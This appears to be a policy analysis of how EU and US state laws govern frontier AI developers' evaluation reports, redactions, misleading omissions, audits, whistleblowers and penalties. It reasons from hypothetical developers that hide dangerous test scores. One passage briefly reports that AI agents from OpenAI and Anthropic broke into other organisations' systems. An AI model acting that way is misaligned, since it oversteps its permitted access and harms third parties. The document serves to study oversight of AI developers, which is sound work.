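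Officials can learn more by pooling samples from several evaluations. A report on 20 evaluations contains at least 100 samples. If the same faulty software affected 5 percent of the attempts in every evaluation, the chance of seeing its effects in at least one sample would be above 99 percent.

The Code does not specify who draws the samples or how anyone can confirm that they are random. Even when 30 percent of transcripts contain a fault, a random set of five has a 17 percent chance of containing none. A company that drew ten such sets would have an 84 percent chance of finding a clean one to submit. The AI Office could prevent this by having the company number its transcripts and then selecting by number which ones the company must submit.

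The Office can do so when it requests further random samples, because signatories must then provide a "sufficiently large number" of them. For an important test, 299 would be a sensible number to request. This duty also gives companies a practical reason to keep their transcripts, since they could not comply without them.

### Grounds for redaction

California, New York and Illinois allow a developer to redact published documents when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. In a useful notice, a company might state that it had removed the name of one tool and the score it produced, because together they would show attackers where to start. Readers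 would then know that the score existed. A notice that mentioned only "sensitive information" would give them almost no information, and arguably would not describe the redaction's character at all.

The duty to explain redactions improves on the earlier bills. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act allowed redactions on similar grounds, but their redaction clauses did not require developers to justify the redactions to readers. The bills relied on officials instead. California's attorney general could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol, and New York's attorney general and homeland security division could have seen a developer's protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

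California's section 22757.12 and the New York rewrite give officials no right to unredacted material. In Illinois, auditors will see unredacted material, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office gets the Model Report with almost no redactions, while a signatory can remove sensitive material from the public summary without marking or explaining the gap.

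None of the states lets a company redact a result merely because it is embarrassing. The virology company would struggle to call its 71 percent score a trade secret, because a competitor would learn very little from the score alone. It could more plausibly argue that publishing the score would endanger the public by revealing that the model was worth attacking, but it would have to make that argument openly.

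The company has the easier option of leaving the figure out of its system card, because these rules apply only to information that a developer removes from a document. If it included the 71 percent and then redacted it, it would have to explain the redaction and keep the figure for five years. If its framework did not require the helpful-only test and it never put the figure in the card, the redaction rules would not require it to notify readers or keep the result. Developers will find it harder to leave results out of Illinois's audit reports, because an outsider writes them and the developer can only redact what is already there.

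## Misleading statements and omissions

A developer that leaves an alarming score out of its system card avoids the redaction rules, but the rest of the card still must not mislead. California, New York and Illinois all ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and these bans are the part of the state laws aimed most directly at half-truths. Their reach depends on which facts are important enough to count and when leaving one out makes a statement misleading, questions that courts have argued over for decades in securities law.

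### What the three states prohibit

The California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly prohibited misleading statements in nearly identical words. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own safety frameworks.

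The clauses do not mention the transparency report, and on a plain reading they also cover statements in a blog post, an interview or a chief executive's testimony to a legislature. But they apply only to statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, so a developer could publish misleading results about its model's ability to manipulate voters without violating them. Smaller developers also face less risk than the wording suggests, because the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois name only large ones.

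All three states exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a "good-faith exception", but good faith alone is not enough. The exception does not protect a developer that honestly made a careless, unreasonable statement, or one that had reasonable grounds for a statement but did not believe it. It seems to depend on what the developer knew when it made the statement, so a discovery in June would not make an honest claim from April unlawful. If the developer repeated the claim in July, however, that would be a new statement, judged by what the developer knew by then.

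None of the three laws defines "materially". Courts would probably look to federal securities law, where rules against false or misleading statements have used similar language for decades.

### An invented report with a missing result

A hypothetical developer tests a new model on 100 tasks involving work with a dangerous virus. The developer's framework sets the danger threshold at 60 percent. The testers try nine configurations, each a different combination of prompts, tools and computing time. The model scores between 38 and 55 percent in eight of them, and 66 percent in the ninth, which has a better search tool and more computing time. The system card contains a table of the eight lower scores, followed by the sentence "No test crossed our danger threshold."

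If the ninth run was a test, that sentence is false. The company's lawyers would probably reply that "test" refers to the eight configurations in the table, which made up the official assessment. The sentence would then be true, but readers will still believe that the company never saw a score above 60. The state bans cover misleading statements as well as false ones, so this argument helps little. The company would do better to argue that the missing score was not material.

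### Whether the missing score is material

The usual definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). Two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of its assets and told them that an investment bank considered the terms fair. They did not mention a later letter in which the bank valued one part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit, well below its market price of $5.25. For an omission to be material under the Court's test, there must be a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have treated the missing fact as important when voting. It is enough that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed their vote.

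The ninth score meets this standard fairly easily. The developer's conclusion depends on comparing scores with the threshold, and all eight scores in its table are below it. A score above the threshold would change how readers assess the evidence, even if they eventually agreed that the model was safe to release.

The definition also spares developers from reporting everything. The appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this standard, partly because companies afraid of liability might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A developer may do hundreds of trial runs while fixing its software, and few readers would benefit from a list of them all.

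The shareholder in *TSC* did not win outright either. The appeals court found that the companies had published the bank's good news and omitted the bad. The Supreme Court doubted that the letter contained anything new and left the question of whether the omission was material for trial. An attorney general who accused a developer of selective disclosure might also need a trial to prove that the missing score was important.

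A test result is often evidence of a danger that may never materialise. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations, although its representatives were meeting the other company. The Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on how probable the merger is and how significant it would be for the company. For the invented developer, materiality would similarly depend on how likely the model is to have the dangerous ability and how much harm could follow. A reasonable reader would want to know that the model might be able to help somebody start an epidemic, even if the developer put the chance at one in five.

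Taken too far, this reasoning could require developers to report every odd score, because the harms that the state laws cover are so large that even a tiny probability might seem to make a result material. A court would likely want a probability that the company's own experts took seriously. The Court in *Basic* also rejected the idea that denying an insignificant fact makes it material. If the ninth configuration had consisted of two tasks that engineers ran to check the software, the sentence "No test crossed our danger threshold" would not make its result material.

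The developer might object that a score of 66 is not reliably different from 60. If the model's true success rate in that configuration were exactly 60 percent, it would score 66 or more on 100 tasks about 13 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only when this probability is below 5 percent.

The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in a 2011 case about Zicam, a cold remedy that some users blamed for their loss of smell. SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* reports the unanimous decision that a drug company can commit securities fraud by not disclosing adverse reactions, even if their number is not statistically significant. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, courts have to consider the "source, content, and context" of such reports. The manufacturer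 had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when it had done no studies of the problem. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* shows that the Court gave this particular weight.

Statistical significance is still relevant, and the developer has a better argument based on the number of configurations. The more it tries, the more likely it is that one will score high by luck. If the true success rate were 55 percent in all nine and the runs were independent, each would have about a 1.7 percent chance of reaching 66. The chance that at least one of them did would be

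1 − (1 − 0.017)^9 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent.

A score of 66 would therefore be unusual but not extraordinary for a model that was really below the threshold. However, the ninth configuration also had a better search tool and more computing time, both good reasons to expect a higher score. The company could run that configuration again and publish both results. This would cost little compared with training the model, so the uncertainty is a poor reason to omit the score.

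### Half-truths and silence

The developer's position would be much stronger if its system card did not mention the virus tasks at all. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. A new international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41 percent.

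An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The investor argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court ruled unanimously that breaking such a requirement is not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must also identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading.

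In one of the Court's examples of a half-truth, a seller tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property, but not about a third that might cut through it. The developer in the invented report, which publishes eight scores and hides the ninth, closely resembles this seller, while a developer that never mentions the virus tasks is more like a seller who doesn't discuss roads at all.

If courts interpret the state bans in the same way, a developer that stays silent will not break them. The wording supports this interpretation because the bans apply to a "statement". The Illinois General Assembly considered a separate bill that, for certain certifications, would also make it a violation "to omit a material fact". The three state laws have no similar words, which would help a developer argue that their bans do not cover silence.

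But complete silence is difficult to maintain. If the developer wrote "we found no evidence of catastrophic risk", readers would assume that it had considered all its relevant results, so omitting the score would make that sentence misleading. Courts also still have to work out how closely a statement must relate to the missing fact, because the Court in *Macquarie* expressly declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

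Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for omitting a material fact "required to be stated" in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. This applies even if the company did not mention the subject. The provision works only because other rules specify what a registration statement must contain.

For the same reason, a ban on half-truths in evaluation reports needs a list of required contents, and the states have both. If the developer's framework covered the ninth configuration, omitting the result from the transparency report would be a violation even if nothing else in the report was misleading. The developer could lawfully say nothing about the result if the framework did not cover that configuration.

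Without a good list of required contents, a ban on half-truths can also encourage developers to write less. A company is more likely to be investigated for publishing eight scores and hiding a ninth than for publishing no scores and making no claim about the tests, although publishing nothing leaves readers knowing even less. Legislators could largely remove this incentive by requiring developers to report every configuration in which a model crossed a danger threshold, along with any reasons for discounting the result.

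### Preliminary results and suspected faults

The developer might instead mention the ninth run, but describe it as "a preliminary run that gave a higher score". This would still be a half-truth, because a "higher" score could be 56 percent, safely below the threshold. Disclosing the 66 percent score and explaining that it was above the threshold would be much fairer. The word "preliminary" would also have to be accurate. It would mislead readers if the run had been as thorough as the other eight and the developer had no plans to repeat it.

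A result can be material even if the developer calls it preliminary. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the companies have agreed on the price and structure of the deal, preferring to judge each case on its facts. Similarly, a developer could not safely adopt a policy that test results become material only once its safety team has formally approved them.

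If the staff left out the 66 percent figure because they believed the run was faulty, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect the company, depending on what the staff knew.

| Why the staff left the score out | Would the exception probably apply? |
|---|---|
| They read the model's answers and found that the grading software had marked many wrong ones as correct | Yes, if correcting the errors brought the score below 60 percent |
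| The score seemed too high, so they assumed there was a fault and did not check | No. They may have been honest, but the assumption was not reasonable |
| The search tool crashed during some tasks | Probably not, because crashes would normally lower the score |
| A manager asked them to find a reason to exclude it | No, because the company was not acting in good faith |

A developer might also present its conclusion as an opinion, such as "we believe the model is below our danger threshold". The Supreme Court considered this kind of statement in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), where a pharmacy company had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it also said that "literal accuracy is not enough", a warning it later quoted in *Macquarie*. A sincere opinion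 can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, investors might assume that the company had consulted a lawyer when it had not.

Readers of the developer's opinion would assume that its staff had considered all the important results and had good reasons for dismissing any above the threshold. If an engineer had guessed that the ninth run was faulty and nobody had checked, the opinion would mislead readers even if everyone at the company believed it. But *Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, so a developer that had investigated the run properly could probably leave out minor doubts.

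The state bans are stricter about honest mistakes than Rule 10b-5. Under that rule, investors have to show that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was at least reckless. The state laws have no such requirement, and their exception does not cover unreasonable statements. A developer that carelessly published a misleading safety claim could therefore break a state ban without committing securities fraud.

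### Anthropic's securities filing

Securities law can also apply directly to what a developer tells investors about risk. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in an offering worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering required a registration statement, so Section 11(a) covers any required facts Anthropic left out of that statement and any misleading statements it made there.

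In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on the same subject. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

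This shows how the cases might apply, but it does not establish that Anthropic broke the law. METR's estimate was public before the shares went on sale, so it was part of the total mix of information. Investors could compare the filing with that estimate but not with the redacted evidence.

Any understatement in the August risk report would violate California's ban only if it was material, concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with Anthropic's framework, and was either unreasonable or made in bad faith. Faster AI research is not itself one of the catastrophic harms in the statute, so a regulator would have to show that the understatement misled readers about one of those harms, how Anthropic managed them, or the framework.

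### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating developers on behalf of their customers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October. The FTC is using its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a law about AI.

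This power may cover some omissions that the state bans do not. In a 1984 decision about International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver, the FTC found that the company's failure to warn customers adequately was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC might make a similar argument against a developer that did not disclose the ninth configuration. But the case would be difficult because most of the people a biological weapon might injure are not the developer's customers.

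### Investors and the people at risk

The definition of materiality in *TSC* has a similar weakness. It concerns what would matter to a shareholder deciding how to vote, but most people at risk from a dangerous model own no shares in its developer. Their interests may even conflict with those of investors. A shareholder might welcome the score of 66 percent as evidence that the model would sell well to drug companies, while a potential victim of an attack would find it alarming.

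Share prices also give courts evidence they would lack in a safety case. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors had relied on a company's public misstatements, because the market price reflects most public information. Nothing comparable measures how much a misleading system card has affected public safety. If a developer hides a dangerous result and no attack follows, there may be no visible sign that the omission mattered. An attorney general would have to use the documents and expert evidence to work out what a reasonable reader would have thought.

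State courts do not have to judge materiality from an investor's point of view. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court also described the conventional test outside securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. A court applying this test would still have to choose whose decision to consider. New York's legislative findings offer some help because they identify "the government and the public" as the intended readers.

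In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. In a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they expect better policy if policymakers and outside experts can see that information.

On this view, the ninth score is material if a competent official or biosecurity expert would probably have treated it as a reason to ask questions, arrange an outside test or press for stronger safeguards. This seems the most sensible interpretation, since these readers are best able to act on a report. This standard could also be stricter than one based on what matters to investors, because an expert would want to know that a better search tool and more computing time had taken the model past the threshold,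 even if that did not affect the company's share price.

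## Who checks the reports and what violations cost

Nobody can argue about whether a missing score was material until someone outside the company learns that it exists. An EU official might demand the hypothetical virology company's 71 percent score, an auditor might find it in the files, or an employee might pass it on. These people have very different access to a developer's records, and most of them are not free to publish everything they find.

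### The AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as originally planned. According to the European Commission, it can now request information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may use these powers when its usual technical dialogues with companies are not enough.

Testing gives officials the deepest access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives August 10 as the date the regulation enters into force. Officials may ask for the model's weights, source code and any access the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company stop logging their work, so that it can't learn the test questions and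 prepare a later model for them. If the virology company still had its helpful-only version, officials could run the biology test on it and would probably get a score close to 71 percent.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must first consider whether an expert has had contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it awkward to choose experts, because the field is small and the best-qualified testers often work with developers.

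Requesting documents takes much less effort than testing a model. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because it covers incomplete information, this rule is stronger than the state bans on misleading statements, which probably do not cover silence. But the rule appears in a clause about requests for information, so it may not apply to a Model Report that a company delivers without a request. An official could avoid this problem by formally requesting every biology result from every version of the model. The company would then risk a fine for leaving the 71 percent out of its answer.

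Officials still need a reason to ask. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The office can also act on warnings from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which allows the Commission to request information, test the model or call for safety measures.

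The Office may not have enough staff to follow up many leads. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter, three civil society groups objected that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

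The Office has begun by asking for information. In *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Office's reach. If they are right, officials may struggle before a model's release to obtain records of its dangerous behaviour in tests.

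The public may not learn what officials find, because the Commission has to protect business secrets. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can disclose information that a company calls confidential if an overriding interest justifies it. The company must get a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must explain its decision. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish an alarming test result.

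### State attorneys general and New York's AI office

State attorneys general can sue developers, but they start with much less information. In California and New York, they can read the public transparency report, and the laws give them no right to test a model or see unredacted documents. They can subpoena records under their general powers, but they need some reason to suspect that a result is missing.

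The Illinois act lets only the state attorney general sue for its main penalties and gives the public no right to sue under it. An outside researcher with proof that a system card was misleading could only pass it on. If the attorney general had more urgent cases, the developer might face no consequences under state AI law.

New York's office in the Department of Financial Services could eventually learn more, because it will receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use and may be able to add reporting requirements. But the office is very new, and the attorney general would have to bring any lawsuit over a misleading report.

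Illinois's emergency management agency will also receive confidential summaries and reports of critical safety incidents. From 2029, the agency must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about those incidents. Readers will be able to see roughly how many incidents occurred, but probably not which developer's published tests failed to predict them.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know about an unpublished result. Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses information to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

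Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester at the virology company would probably qualify, but a communications manager who cut the 71 percent from the system card probably would not. This section would not protect even the tester for giving the score to a journalist.

The protection is also weaker if the omission was legal. Suppose the company's framework did not cover the helpful-only test, and the company published nothing misleading about it. The tester would then have no violation to report and would have to argue that the score revealed a specific and substantial danger. That might be difficult with only one test result, especially if the company thought its safeguards were adequate.

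Large developers in Illinois must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. They must update an employee who raises a concern every month and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused. However, the act's civil penalties do not cover retaliation, so an employee who lost a job would have to rely on other laws. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, including California's, but not in New York's RAISE Act.

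### What the Illinois audit will test

From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, misleading statements and redactions. The act does not require the auditor to rerun tests or confirm that every published result is true. An auditor could correctly find that the virology company had carried out the assessments in its framework and published a summary on time, without checking whether 31 percent fairly measured the model's ability.

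A careful auditor would probably look further, because section 10 includes the ban on misleading statements. Checking compliance with it would require comparing the company's public claims with its unpublished results. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company might object that internal research outside its framework was not necessary. The auditor could reply that it can't recognise a half-truth without knowing what the company left out. The auditor seems to have the better argument, but would need to suspect that the research existed before requesting it.

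The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for model weights and dangerous test questions, but they would make it harder to check a long set of results.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. This last item could be especially useful, because if the auditor read policies and interviewed managers but never looked at test records, the audit would be weak evidence that the published scores were representative.

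Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would help them find mistakes without having to publish the results.

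Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

### Independent evaluators under the EU Code

An independent evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks what the company did. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require outside evaluations, but the Code of Practice does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, or if it could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

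The second exception is necessary because few organisations can test for biological or hacking risks, and several developers may want the same ones at once. But it could reward poor planning, because a company that started looking a week before release might truthfully report that nobody was available. The AI Office could fairly answer that a reasonable effort starts earlier, since the company would have known for months that a release was coming.

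Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the company should give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and data from inside the model as it runs. An evaluator with this access could run the virology test and find that the model scores about 71 percent, without learning that the company had found the same. The evaluator's report would reveal the danger, but only someone with access to the company's records could establish that the company had left out its own result.

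### Voluntary access for outside evaluators

At least one developer has voluntarily given outsiders access to such records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wanted outside evaluators to examine this information and share their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.

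Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. For its November assessment, described below, METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This protection is valuable because readers at least know when important evidence is missing.

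SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that voluntary access is not equivalent to regulation, since METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a release. But METR can publish criticism, and Anthropic would attract more criticism if it ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report. The objection about social ties also applies to the Illinois audit, because the act's independence rule covers only financial interests.

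CSIS describes agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, assesses the capabilities and national security implications of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. The government's testers might discover a dangerous ability that a company later leaves out of its system card.

### What METR saw that the public did not

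Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports on the dangers from its models, and METR's reviews of them show how much an outsider with more access can learn. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, then an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. METR promised a further review if Anthropic's revisions included anything else that materially affected METR's opinion.

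Anthropic's August risk report contained something close to a half-truth about the speed of AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

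The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to put the figure below 2. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of 1.3, so readers couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Even a short note that the true figure might exceed 2 would have made this clear without revealing how Anthropic reached its estimate.

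Anthropic's redactions caused a similar problem in METR's November assessment. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Outsiders cannot check this, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

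### Maximum penalties

The EU can impose far larger fines than the states. Its maximum is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The table applies each maximum to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $2.3 million an hour.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
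|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| European Union | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

An attorney general might be able to count each misleading statement as a separate violation. For ten statements, the maximum penalty would be $10 million in California and $28 million in Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine). The larger figure is only 0.14 percent of the developer's revenue. The Illinois act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat ten similar sentences in one system card as a single violation.

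These amounts are small compared with the cost of delaying a product. Suppose the developer expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its revenue, or about $5.5 million a day. If publishing an alarming result delayed the release by a week, the developer would postpone or lose about $38 million in sales. A $1 million penalty would hardly discourage it from hiding the result, even if it expected the state to find out. To deter violations, the state laws probably depend more on the bad publicity and private lawsuits that could follow.

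The EU's fines are more likely to deter a large company, though actual fines may be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and what commitments the company made under the Code. It must also give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Formal steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent on court challenges. Signatories must also keep descriptions of their evaluations for ten years.

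The Commission's power to keep a model off the market may be a stronger threat than a fine. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can use this power before it opens proceedings for a fine. A developer that depends on its newest model could lose more from several months without European sales than from a fine.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and CSIS describes several attempts to limit it. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined further funding restrictions. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a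 light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute. Illinois passed its act despite these efforts. At the signing in July, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

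Developers can reasonably complain about having to follow several similar laws. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state act. The federal law's incident reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, and it must require comparable independent audits. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois act.

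The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft released in June, would go much further by overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Its prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, as Uuk reports, but the draft has a sponsor from each party. If Congress passed it in 2027 without adding a federal audit requirement, the first Illinois audits could be delayed from 2028 until at least 2030.

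## How developers complied in 2025 and 2026

The EU's rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and California's since January 2026. New York and Illinois do not require reports until January 2027, so compliance there cannot be judged yet. In California, anyone can compare a developer's published report with its published framework, and critics have accused several companies of falling short. In the EU, the fullest reports are confidential, so outsiders know little beyond which companies have promised to write them.

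### Who signed the EU Code

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it promised to deliver Model Reports but has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

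In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21, because eight companies had left and one had joined. The page doesn't give reasons for the departures. None of the eight was a frontier developer, and all the large developers on the April list were still there.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to evaluation reports, because the Safety and Security Chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Most signatories probably have no Model Report to write. For evaluation reports, the most important signatories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta is the most important developer missing from the list, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act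 if they offer models it covers in the EU.

### What outsiders know about Model Reports

The Commission's page lists the signatories but not the Model Reports they have submitted, so readers can't tell whether a company delivered a report on a particular model or used the extension of up to 15 business days. The page also doesn't collect the public summaries that Measure 10.2 sometimes requires. OpenAI's framework treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, so the company's system cards may also serve as its public summaries. But a Model Report must contain items such as random samples from each evaluation, so the AI Office presumably receives something longer than the public does.

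The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which lets outsiders check compliance. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one, so about a third of the expected summaries were missing. The lab graded 38 of the 39, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C– and D for usefulness. It concluded that most providers were treating the summary as a formality instead of giving readers information they could use.

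The Commission later wrote to developers that had not published this information, as its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anyone could have pointed out the gaps, though the Commission may have found them itself. Outsiders cannot do the same for Model Reports, because they can see neither the reports nor a list of them. The low grades also suggest that companies may do the minimum when a rule requires only a summary, though they might take more care over safety tests than over descriptions of their data.

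### The AI Office's first requests

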